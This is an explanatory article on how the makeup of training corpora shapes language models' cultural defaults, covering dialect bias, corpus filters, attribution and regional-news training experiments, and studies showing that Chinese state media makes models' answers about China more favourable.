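Nayeem and Rafiei then measured the models' average loss per token on pairs of sentences that differed only in one American or British form. In the main test, they kept only pairs with the same number of tokens, to remove the tokenizers' direct effect on length. All ten models still had a higher loss on the British version. The ten were five base models and their post-trained versions, and in every family the gap was wider after post-training. That resembles other evidence that post-training narrows a model's cultural range, but the researchers note that only a controlled experiment could show that post-training caused the wider gap.

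They also had ten models answer questions in about 50 words. Some questions were formal, from a collection of Google searches, and some were informal, from a Reddit forum. The researchers removed any question that already contained an American or British form. When they asked for "English", DiAlign classified most answers as American. Asking for "British English" lowered that share, but by very different amounts:

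| Model | Formal: English | Formal: British English | Informal: English | Informal: British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

The British model, StableLM-2, was among the three that changed least. All three are small, so they may simply be worse at following the instruction. The larger models are no longer current, and newer ones might follow it more fully.

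DiAlign scored the training corpora as 72% to 80% American and the answers to the plain request as 66% to 79% American. These similar figures don't establish that models reproduce the proportions in their training text, because any tendency of DiAlign to overrate American English would raise both. The scores for British English are also hard to judge without answers from British people to the same questions, which would show how many 50-word British texts DiAlign wrongly labels as American.

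The study is strong evidence of a default in wording, but it doesn't test which country a model assumes when answering factual questions. A model could use the American spelling "color" and still give the British emergency number.

### How filters change a country's share

All these web corpora had been through filters before anyone counted their spellings. Much of a raw crawl is spam, menus and duplicate pages, so developers throw most of it away. Like Olmo 3's topic weights, filters can change countries' shares without looking at a page's country. If country c supplies a share s_c of the raw text and the filter keeps a fraction k_c of that text, the country's share afterwards is

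s_c × k_c ÷ Σ_j (s_j × k_j)

A filter changes the countries' shares of a corpus only if it keeps a larger fraction of some countries' text than of others'. Suppose, with invented figures, that the raw English text is 60% American, 15% British and 25% from elsewhere, and that the filter keeps 20% of the American text, 15% of the British and 10% of the rest. The finished corpus will be 72% American, 13% British and 15% from elsewhere. A second filter that kept text at the same rates would raise the American share to 80% and cut the share from elsewhere to 8%.

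Of all the filters, the choice of languages probably has the largest effect. English makes up about 41% of Common Crawl's pages, but Nayeem and Rafiei cite shares of 93% for GPT-3's training data and about 90% for Llama 2's and Claude 2's. To get from 41% to 90%, developers would have to keep English text at about 13 times the rate of other text. This comparison is rough because the models are old, they trained on more than web pages, and a share of pages is not a share of tokens. Such a filter removes most text from Japan. It removes less from India, but what remains comes from Indians who publish in English, and their customs and opinions may differ from those of people who write in Hindi or Tamil.

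An English filter could also remove some English text. A Nigerian page that mixes English with Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin may get a lower English score than a page from Ohio, and the filter will remove it if that score is below the developer's cut-off. Such errors are plausible because language detectors perform poorly on real web text.

Quality filters can have a similar effect. Many are classifiers that score pages by how closely they resemble a set of good examples, such as encyclopaedia articles or well-rated forum answers. If most of the examples are American, a well-written page about Kenyan land law may score lower than an equally good page about mortgages in Texas. The effect grows if developers also repeat the best-scoring text, as the Olmo 3 team did.

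Two of the corpora in Nayeem and Rafiei's study, C4 and RefinedWeb, come from Common Crawl but went through different filters. Their DiAlign scores differ by less than half a percentage point, so the choice between these two sets of filters seems to matter little for the balance between American and British English. Both sets could still have favoured American text to the same degree, and the comparison can't show what happened to text from Kenya. Finding that out would require counting countries in the same crawl before and after each filter.

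### Did the model memorise the answer?

A corpus count does not show which text a model used for a particular answer. Investigating that requires a model whose whole training corpus is public and searchable. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and its corpus, Dolma. The model completed sentences about what a neighbour from a given culture probably likes to eat or is probably wearing, producing 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures. Another model then picked out the foods and clothes mentioned in the completions.

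Their method, called MEMOED, then decides whether the model memorised the link between an item and a culture:

1. Find all the documents in Dolma that mention the item, and see which of them also name the culture, either by country or by nationality.
2. Keep the documents that connect the two. A document qualifies if it names the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined and the item appears within 2,048 tokens of the culture's name. (That is the most text OLMo-7B can read at once.) A document that names the culture only half as often as the others combined can still qualify, but the item must then be within two sentences of the name.
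3. Divide the number of qualifying documents by the number of all documents that mention the item. This is the culture's contribution score for that item.
4. Compare the scores of all the cultures for which the model gave the item. The item counts as memorised for a culture whose score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If the model gave the item for five cultures or fewer, the highest score wins, provided it is above 1/110.

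Suppose the model gave miso soup as an answer for 20 cultures. If 30% of the documents that mention miso soup qualify for Japan and 1% qualify for each other culture, Japan's score is 4.4 standard deviations above the average, and miso soup counts as memorised for Japan. These figures are invented, but the study found this kind of peak for biryani and none for roast turkey.

The threshold works badly for food and clothing that several cultures share. If three of the 20 cultures each scored 30%, they would be only 2.4 standard deviations above the average, and the item would not count as memorised for any of them. The study treats biryani as an Indian dish that the model carried over to Pakistan, although it is also a staple of Pakistani cooking. Some of the answers that the study classifies as borrowed from another culture are therefore correct.

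To check MEMOED, the researchers asked 257 people born in eight of the countries which items were typical of their culture. MEMOED's results matched their answers fairly well on clothing (an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and less well on food (0.67). Part of the disagreement comes from items that are common in a country but not typical of it, such as business suits, which MEMOED counted as memorised for Japan.

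| Result | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Different items the model gave | 2,370 | 1,002 |
| Share of those items that were memorised | 46% | 26% |
| Cultures with at least one memorised item | 97 of 110 | 45 of 110 |
| Share of responses from memorised links | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of responses from items given for most cultures | 79% | 91% |

The 46% and the 4.1% differ so much because the model had learned many local dishes but rarely named them. It usually answered with items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. The 98 foods and 110 items of clothing that came up for more than half the cultures dominated the responses. Nearly all of these common clothing items appeared in Dolma at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones.

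Such answers show that naming a culture in the prompt isn't always enough to bring out local knowledge. Given the words "My neighbor is Japanese", a model can still name a food that is common everywhere rather than one typical of Japan. These answers need not be wrong. Many people in Kenya wear jeans, and a person asked to guess a Kenyan neighbour's clothes might also say jeans.

About 42% of the food responses for Mexico came from memorised links, compared with none for Trinidad. Cultures mentioned in more documents generally had more memorised items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. When a culture had few documents about food, the model was also more likely to give it dishes memorised for another culture.

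Part of that relationship is built into the method, because an item can count as memorised only if enough documents mention it together with the culture. MEMOED examines the corpus and the answers but not how the model produced them, so an item can count as memorised even if the model would have given it without any of the qualifying documents.

### Matching an answer's exact words

Another approach is to search the corpus for exact phrases from a model's answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin et al., 2025) used OLMoTrace to do this for OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral dilemmas in six languages. Only about 3% of the tokens in the English answers were part of matching phrases, and the figures for the other languages were similarly low. The model was therefore not simply copying moral judgements from its training text.

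The matching pages were usually in the same language as the answer (97% of the time for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers mostly matched pages from the corresponding parts of the world, but the researchers often couldn't identify the culture behind the pages that matched Arabic and Spanish answers. The ten pages that came up most often for Arabic answers were mostly in English, as were the ten for Hindi.

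Exact matching almost always links an answer to pages in the same language, because a Hindi phrase can hardly match an English page. If the model learned a moral principle from American philosophy blogs and then expressed it in Hindi, the search would find Hindi pages with similar wording and miss the blogs. Farid and colleagues caution that a match doesn't establish that a document caused a judgement.

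### Removing the documents behind a fact

Counts and traces show that a model's output correlates with its training text. To find out whether the text causes the output, researchers have to change the corpus and train the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this for short stretches of training in *Rewriting History*, using OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested whether a model learns a fact because the two names in it appear in the same document. Many of the facts, such as the architect Fumihiko Maki's Japanese citizenship, linked a person, place or work to a country.

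They went back to a copy of the model saved shortly before it learned a set of facts. In the next batch of training text, they replaced every document that contained both names from one of those facts with an unrelated document. Then they repeated the training and tested the model again. Even identical training runs gave slightly different results, so they ran each version five times.

The model got fewer of the facts right, while its accuracy on other facts barely changed. Documents that contain both names therefore help a model learn a fact. But accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if the model had always guessed the most common answer. It must also have learned from other text, perhaps documents it had read earlier or a chain of documents that connected the names indirectly.

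In a broader version, the researchers replaced every document that contained either name. This stopped the learning completely but affected 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% in the first version. In the reverse experiment, they moved documents with both names into an earlier batch, and the model learned more of the facts early, though not all of them.

Harder questions often have no pair of names to search for, so the researchers used search engines to find relevant documents. Replacing the best matches from a keyword search cut the larger model's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions from 85% to 47%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%.

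These experiments tested facts with one correct answer, early in training, rather than customs or defaults, but they still suggest how far to trust methods like MEMOED. Documents that mention a culture and a dish together are probably a cause of the model's knowledge of that dish, but unlikely to be the only one. The model may have learned more about a culture with few such documents than the count implies.

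A default assumption would be harder to test this way. Researchers can search for the documents behind a fact by the names in them, but much of the text that could teach a model to assume the United States never mentions the country. Researchers would have to change how much of the corpus comes from each country, using text whose origin they already know.

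## Training models from scratch on chosen regions

Newspapers make this kind of experiment possible, because each one has a known home. Mukherjee and colleagues took English articles from News on the Web, a licensed collection that records every article's web address and country. They then trained 31 models from scratch on different selections of those articles. Some of the 17 countries had too little text for a model of their own, so the researchers grouped them by continent:

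| Continent | Countries | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania | 4 million |
| America | Canada, Jamaica, United States | 10 million |
| Asia | Bangladesh, Hong Kong, India, Malaysia, Pakistan, Philippines, Sri Lanka | 7.5 million |
| Europe | Ireland, United Kingdom | 5.6 million |

"Europe" here means the British and Irish press, and "Asia" leaves out everything that Indian or Malaysian papers publish in other languages.

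Ten of the models had 0.5 billion parameters and 21 had 1 billion. All used the design of Llama 3.2, a model family from Meta, with the same settings, and each trained on 41.9 billion tokens. Any differences between models of the same size should therefore come from their training articles or the labels on those articles. The researchers used a single random seed, so small differences could be due to chance, but the main ones are far too large to be explained that way.

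### One continent at a time

The researchers held back 1,000 articles from each continent and measured perplexity on them. These are the results for models with 1 billion parameters that trained on one continent, without any labels:

| Trained on | African news | American news | Asian news | European news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10.5 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| America | 15.1 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
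| Asia | 15.6 | 15.8 | 8.3 | 18.0 |
| Europe | 17.3 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 9.3 |

Every model predicts news best, by a wide margin, when it comes from the same continent as the model's training text. Because the researchers chose that text, this is firm evidence that it caused the difference.

This evidence is about how well a model predicts text, though, not how well it advises users. Part of the home advantage probably comes from spelling, currency names and newspapers' stock phrases, which help a model guess the next token but contain little that a user would want to know.

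The Africa model does far worse on other continents' news than the other models do on African news. It is a weaker model, with the highest perplexity of the four even on its home news. The table doesn't show that African news is unusually different from the rest. The America model's perplexity is only slightly higher on African news than on European news, and the Europe model's is only slightly higher on African news than on Asian news.

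Repetition is a likely reason. The Africa model trained on the same number of tokens as the others but had the fewest articles. *MAPLE* (2026), an expanded version of the same study, reports that these articles were also the shortest, averaging 243 tokens against 254 to 341 for the other regions. If those averages are accurate, the Africa model made more than 40 passes through its corpus, while the America model made 12 to 16. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the gains from repetition shrink quickly after about 16 passes.

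The published training records also suggest overfitting. The smaller Africa model had a perplexity of 8.0 on training text and 10.9 on new articles (iamshnoo, *africa_without_metadata_500m*). The gap was smaller for a Europe model, at 8.8 and 10.2 (iamshnoo, *europe_with_metadata_500m*), and smallest for a model trained on all four continents, at 8.5 and 8.8 (Hugging Face, *combined only continent with metadata 1b step2k*). The comparison is rough because the Europe and four-continent models had labels, and the four-continent model was also larger.

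Doubling the parameters improved the America, Asia and Europe models on every continent's news. The Africa model barely improved on African news and got worse on news from every other continent, with its score on American news rising from 23.6 to 26.2.

*MAPLE* suggests that the articles' content also contributed to the weakness. About 76% of the African articles fell under one broad theme, development and society, compared with 57% to 63% elsewhere, and they shared few names with other continents' news. Training every model on 4 million articles would help separate the effects of content and repetition. Either way, a developer who trained a model only on a small country's newspapers would risk the same weakness.

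### One model for all four continents

When an article mentions "the prime minister", a global model may not have seen enough of the article to tell whether this means the British, Indian or Jamaican one. A single-country model doesn't have this problem.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore trained some models on articles with a source label above the headline. The label is a few lines long and gives the web address, country and continent. The model learns to predict each article given its label, and a user can later put a label before a question. In the two-factor formula, the label changes the default, P(c | question), but not each country's share of the corpus.

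With labels, the global model predicted each continent's news about as well as the labelled model trained on that continent alone, though the local models were often slightly better. On a test that mixed all four continents, the global model did much better than the local models. Only about 15% of the pooled articles were African, so the global model came close to the Africa model with far less African text in its training data.

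The remaining gap narrowed as the models grew. Going from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters cut the global models' perplexity by 1.4 to 1.8 points on every test set, but cut the labelled local models' perplexity on their home news by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. This would fit with the smaller global model being too small to store facts about four continents. Two sizes are too few to show whether the gap would disappear in a model hundreds of times larger.

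Labels helped the local models too, lowering the Africa model's perplexity on home news from 10.5 to 9.1 and the America model's from 9.0 to 8.4. But a model has to be trained with labels to benefit from them. When the researchers added labels only at test time, perplexity on home news hardly changed for three of the models and rose to 11.4 for the Africa model. Models trained with labels but tested without them had perplexity on home news at most 0.4 points higher than models trained and tested without labels.

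### Leaving out one continent

Labels can't replace missing text. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained global models on text from three continents at a time, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Whichever continent they left out, perplexity rose on both that continent's news and the mixed test, with or without labels.

The increases were similar in size, but leaving out America generally had the smallest effect, even though America supplied more articles than any other continent. To find out why, *MAPLE* used the model trained without American news to sort 1,000 test articles into four clusters, based on how similarly the model represented them. The clusters didn't match the continents. The largest contained 146 American and 126 European articles, and another contained 132 African and 125 Asian ones. British and Irish news apparently covers many of the same topics as American news.

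Foreign reporting on the United States may be another reason. Newspapers in Lagos, Delhi and London cover American elections, companies and films, so a model can learn a great deal about America without training on any American newspapers. If so, removing American sources to weaken a model's American default might leave much of it in place. This is a guess, since these runs measured perplexity and not defaults.

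The experiments also compare only three amounts of a continent's news in the training data: none, its natural share, and all of the data. Developers usually consider smaller changes, such as raising African text from 15% of the mix to 30%, and the results don't show how much that would help.

### Why the web address is enough

A global model trained with web addresses as the only labels did at least as well as one trained with address, country and continent labels, although the researchers had expected the full set to work better. The address-only model had lower perplexity whether the test articles carried all three labels, addresses alone or no labels.

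Of the 15.6 million web addresses in the global training set, 42.7% already revealed the country through a code, usually in an ending such as .ng or .ie. An address without a code can still identify the newspaper. After training on thousands of articles from the same .com site, a model can learn that the site covers Nairobi, and which topics and phrases are common there. When the researchers hid only the country codes, the results stayed closer to those with full labels than to those with none.

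A country label treats a financial daily and a tabloid from the same country as the same source. *Beyond URLs* found that the labels that speed up pretraining are the fine-grained ones, including some that describe a document's quality in detail. *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, however, found that only URLs sped up training, and it found no clear benefit from quality scores or topic labels.

The method also works on ordinary web pages. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address in front of its text. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched a standard one with 33% less training text. Putting the invented address "factquizmaster.com" before the prompt raised accuracy on commonsense questions by 6 percentage points. Web crawls already store each page's address, so developers could add these labels without first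 working out where every page came from.

*MAPLE* also tested whether a simple classifier could identify an article's country of origin from a model's internal state. The classifier was right 52% of the time when the model had read only the headline, and 89.5% of the time when the model had been trained on addresses and had just read one. Much of that improvement is unsurprising, since the address often identifies the country. The 52% is more interesting because it means that a model trained without labels had learned to infer the country from small clues about half the time.

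### From predicting news to answering questions

To test knowledge more directly, Mukherjee and colleagues had two versions of GPT-5.2 write 800 multiple-choice questions about facts likely to appear in the news, 200 for each continent. Two people checked the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the global models on general instructions so that they could answer the questions.

The labelled global model got 71.1% right, more than the unlabelled one. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a Meta assistant of similar size, got 71.7% after training on far more text. These scores exclude the 86 questions that at least one model failed to answer properly.

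Nearly matching Llama is impressive for a model trained only on news, but the test favored it because the questions covered the same kind of material and the same years as its training text. The questions also had to be unambiguous, so they tested local knowledge rather than which country the model assumes by default. The labels in the test prompts may not even have named the right country, since the researchers drew them at random, according to the paper's appendix. The result therefore suggests that labels help a model learn more from the same text, but it doesn't show that they steer the model to the right country.

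*MAPLE* replaced this test with 18,700 new questions and matched each label to the country in question. Of these, 17,000 can be answered without knowing the label. The other 1,700 name no country and have different answers in two places. One asks what a newspaper would call a full-day kindergarten programme for four- and five-year-olds, which is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. The researchers also added models with 3 billion parameters. These are the gains from using labels in both training and the prompt, compared with using none, in percentage points:

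| Measure | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the question settles the country | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| Accuracy when it doesn't | +6.7 | +9.2 |
| Questions answered correctly for both countries | +1.9 | +8.8 |

Labels helped much more when the model had to work out which country the question was about. In terms of the two-factor formula, they mostly changed the default and added only a little local knowledge. The larger model was much better at giving both answers, which suggests the smaller one often didn't know one of them.

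Part of the gain comes from naming the country in the prompt. *MAPLE* reports that training with labels still helped when both models got the same labelled prompt. But models trained without labels can also use such prompts. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose by 10.5 percentage points for both countries when the prompt included a label. Others gained much less, and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct became less accurate on both kinds of question.

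The labelled model's accuracy fell as the researchers attached wrong labels to more of the questions, while the unlabelled model's accuracy hardly changed. For example, an app that chose the label from a phone's location would give British answers to a Nigerian visiting London who asked about a Nigerian form.

GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions for the new test, and a model is more likely to ask about facts it knows, so the most obscure local facts are probably missing. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 questions and accepted all 50 that made clear which country they meant and 46 of the 50 that didn't. In three of the four rejected questions, the answers for the two countries were too similar. Faulty questions affect both models, so they are unlikely to explain the gains.

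In a smaller test of values, the models answered survey questions for 15 countries, and the researchers placed the answers on a map of national values. The labelled 1-billion-parameter model's answers were 1.4 units from the right country on average, compared with 6.9 for the unlabelled model's. But the right country was among the three nearest for only three of the 15. The unlabelled models' answers fell outside the range of real countries, so the labels seem to have made the answers more like those of people in general without matching them to a particular country.

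### Knowledge that crosses languages

All of these models were trained only on English text, but much of the writing about a country is in its own languages. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, tested whether facts a model learns in one language help it answer questions in another. An ordinary model might get better at answering questions in Tibetan because it has learned new facts, or just because its Tibetan has improved.

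The researchers pretrained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on English Wikipedia, about 5 billion tokens, after removing every character outside the Latin alphabet. They then continued its pretraining separately on Korean, Chinese, Tibetan and Mongolian, for about 750 million tokens each. Half of the new text was in the one language, and half consisted of sentences with their English translations. There were two versions of each training run:

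- **Paired:** each sentence appeared in the same document as its translation, so the model could learn which words correspond.
- **Separated:** the same sentences appeared as independent documents in random order, so the model never saw a sentence next to its translation.

Both versions of the training data contained the same sentences. If the paired model answers more questions correctly, the extra correct answers are an estimate of how much knowledge transferred between the languages. The researchers chose languages with their own scripts because words and letters shared with English would have given the separated model another way to connect those languages to English.

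They tested the models on 268 to 598 questions about each culture, in both English and the culture's own language. The table shows what crossed, along with how often the facts appeared per document in the local-language text compared with English Wikipedia:

| Culture | From English to the local language | From the local language to English | Frequency in local text relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
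| Koreans | Clear | Clear | 1.8 times |
| Han Chinese | Clear | Clear | About the same |
| Tibetans | Little | Clear | 62 times |
| Mongols in China | Little | Clear | 24 times |

The researchers' explanation is that facts transfer between languages more easily when they appear often in the language where the model learns them. English Wikipedia contains relatively little about Tibetan customs, so the model had little to transfer into Tibetan. The individual facts that transferred from English fit this pattern, appearing 9.0 times on average in the English corpus, compared with 4.2 times for all facts tested. In the other direction, the figures were 4.7 and 2.2.

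These counts don't prove that frequency helps a model transfer a fact to another language, because frequent facts are also easier to learn, and a model has to learn a fact before it can transfer it. The counts are also approximate, because another model judged which documents contained each fact, and for Tibetan and Mongolian that model relied on machine translations.

For Korean, Tibetan and Mongolian, the paired models kept improving on the English questions even though continued pretraining usually makes a model forget some of its English. Local-language text can therefore add knowledge that a model can use in English, at least when translations connect the two. Zhang and colleagues used a much higher proportion of translated text than most small languages could supply. But large models have connections between languages that this experiment deliberately removed, such as shared alphabets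 and pages that mix languages.

GPT-4o wrote the questions about the three cultures in China from a government commission's book on the country's ethnic groups. Native speakers checked them for accuracy, but the choice of topics still reflects the book. The test also covers only facts with one right answer, so it doesn't measure which culture a model assumes by default. Even so, the Tibetan results show that a filter that keeps only English would remove Tibetan text that can improve a model's answers about Tibet in English as well as in Tibetan.

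## Chinese state media: a small body of consistent text

Experiments with regional text have mostly tested how well models predict articles and recall facts. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a country's text also changes how favourably a model describes that country's government. The *Nature* article reports six linked studies, the first five about China.

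China suits this question because researchers can identify some of the text that its government controls. The Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies write articles and direct newspapers to print them. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that some of them had identified in earlier work as probably scripted this way. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought, and call the combined collection state-coordinated media.

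### State media in an open corpus

The first study searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus made from Common Crawl. The researchers compared runs of five words and counted a document as a match if its overlap with a state-coordinated article scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that cut-off. One thought that 86% of the pairs had copied from each other or from a shared source, and the other thought that 95% had.

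About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The match rate in relevant text matters more than the overall rate, and among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, it ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues also compared state-coordinated text with Chinese Wikipedia. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way as for state-coordinated text, 0.13% of documents matched, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common. They also report that the state-coordinated matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because they identified the Wikipedia pages by web address, and CulturaX may have dropped some of those pages as duplicates of copies elsewhere.

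Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all those sites would keep most of the matching documents. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matches share passages with an official article rather than reprinting it, probably because standard official wording spreads across the Chinese web. Some matches may therefore be company pages that repeat a slogan but otherwise have little to do with politics.

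### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so for their models the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was close to the original. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, which was at least as high as the rate for phrases from other web pages.

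A model might complete an official phrase correctly just because the phrase is formulaic and easy to guess. To check this, the researchers looked up how each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million documents. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings always continued the same way, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, which included website copyright notices. This made the official phrases harder to guess, so the models had probably seen them in training. The test can't show how much of this text the models were trained on, or whether it affected their answers.

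The researchers reran several of the studies on newer models and posted the results on the project's website. One page, *Memorization Evidence*, reports that newer and larger models memorise more of the phrases. Part of the increase may come from a change in the test, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment. Larger models also memorise more of their training text in general, so the increase doesn't show that developers are using more state media.

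### Adding scripted news to a model

The third study changed the training text. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that the government had written.
- **Other state-controlled news:** articles from Chinese newspapers that did not come from a script. The researchers matched each one to a scripted article of similar length from the same year and on the same broad topic.
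- **General web text:** CulturaX pages of similar length, leaving out any with more than slight overlap with state-coordinated media.

The general web text shows the effect of training on more Chinese text alone. Comparing the two sets of news shows what effect the scripts have beyond that of ordinary Chinese journalism. The two sets are loosely matched, because the topics were as broad as "local politics" and paired articles could cover different events.

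Each training run used 64,000 passages of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. They fine-tuned each copy on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. Then they asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 fine-tuned on the same instructions but given no extra Chinese text, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the extra text made no difference, each model's answer would be chosen about half the time.

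After 6,400 passages of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. That is at most 3.3 million tokens, or less than a millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. One question was whether China is an autocracy:

| Extra training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
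| General web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

Results on other questions were less clear-cut. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on other state-controlled news answered that they are but listed several problems. The model trained on general web text described them as fair without reservation and wrongly added that China has a multi-party electoral system.

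Thousands of scripted articles can express the same view of the government, which may explain why so little text had such a large effect even though Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many exposures to one person's details to store a fact. The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, and the study didn't test whether the model had learned any facts about China.

The effect carried over to other languages. The training text used mainland China's simplified characters, and the largest changes elsewhere were in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean. Of the three, traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese and Korean the fewest. Zhang and colleagues had to supply translations to connect languages with separate scripts, but Chinese and Japanese already share many characters. English answers about China also became somewhat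 more favourable. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training hadn't just made the model more positive about everything.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller Meta model. Scripted news again made its answers about China more favourable, with effects in other languages too.

### How far the experiment applies to commercial models

Llama 2 suits this test because its original training data contained almost no state-coordinated media. It is also easy to influence, since it had been trained on little other Chinese text that might counteract the scripts. The Llama 3.1 result shows that the effect isn't limited to one model. A harder test would use a model already trained on a great deal of Chinese, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

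The order of training probably made the effect larger. The text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most, as Li, Zhang and colleagues found with maths. Waight and colleagues advise caution about their experiment for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The extra training text was also all scripted news, whereas a commercial developer would mix scripted news with far more text from other sources.

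One of *Nature*'s reviewers similarly objected that commercial corpora mix propaganda with neutral and even opposing text. The researchers replied that state-coordinated text makes up a fairly large share of Chinese pages about leaders and institutions. They also pointed out that the model was fine-tuned after it was trained on the scripted news.

But that fine-tuning was brief and mostly in English. When the researchers translated the instructions into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank. Commercial post-training is far more extensive and could weaken the effect further.

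A more realistic experiment would be to pretrain the same model from scratch twice, once with state-coordinated text at its natural share and once without it. Waight and colleagues considered this too expensive for large models, but it should be feasible for small ones like Mukherjee and colleagues' regional models. Until then, the third study is good evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not that it has changed GPT's or Claude's by any particular amount.

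### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese state media has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this first with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared its answers to the same questions in the two languages. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants couldn't tell which had originally been in Chinese.

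For questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable. For questions about other countries, the average was 52.8%, close to chance, but the Chinese answers were clearly more favourable on some of those questions and clearly less favourable on others.

The researchers then used larger sets of questions, with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 69% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese.

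The fifth study used 952 questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, because researchers' questions can be blunter than what real users would ask. Most came from recorded ChatGPT conversations and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers again tended to be more favourable in Chinese.

The researchers also looked at 98 ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics. Users asked it to write something, such as a school essay, in 46 of them and asked a question in 29. A favourable slant in that writing could reach people who never used a chatbot. These users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access, so they may not be typical.

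These comparisons can't establish that state media caused the difference. People who write in Chinese may simply view China more favourably than people who write in English. Censorship could also have a similar effect by removing criticism from the web. If so, deleting every scripted article would leave part of the slant in place. The difference could also come from post-training, which other research identifies as the source of models' geopolitical preferences.

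The difference has persisted in newer models. *Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, covers nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all nine were more favourable to China in Chinese. Messing, one of the researchers, writes that the difference tends to be larger in newer models than in the original ones. That comparison is uncertain because the rerun used different judges and excluded questions that a model refused to answer, almost a quarter of the total for Gemini.

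A small difference between languages doesn't mean that a model is neutral. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, the Chinese answer was more favourable than the English one only 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised China's political system. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compares different models' answers in the same language, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

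Chatbots can also pick up state media by searching the web, so removing it from the training text would not keep it out of their answers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. They did worse in Mandarin than in English, and NewsGuard attributes this to the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language.

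### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. This threshold excluded languages such as Spanish, whose training text includes the press of many countries. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

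The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about that country tended to be in its own language compared with English. For countries with the freest press, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national one. In the newer models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries (37 plus China).

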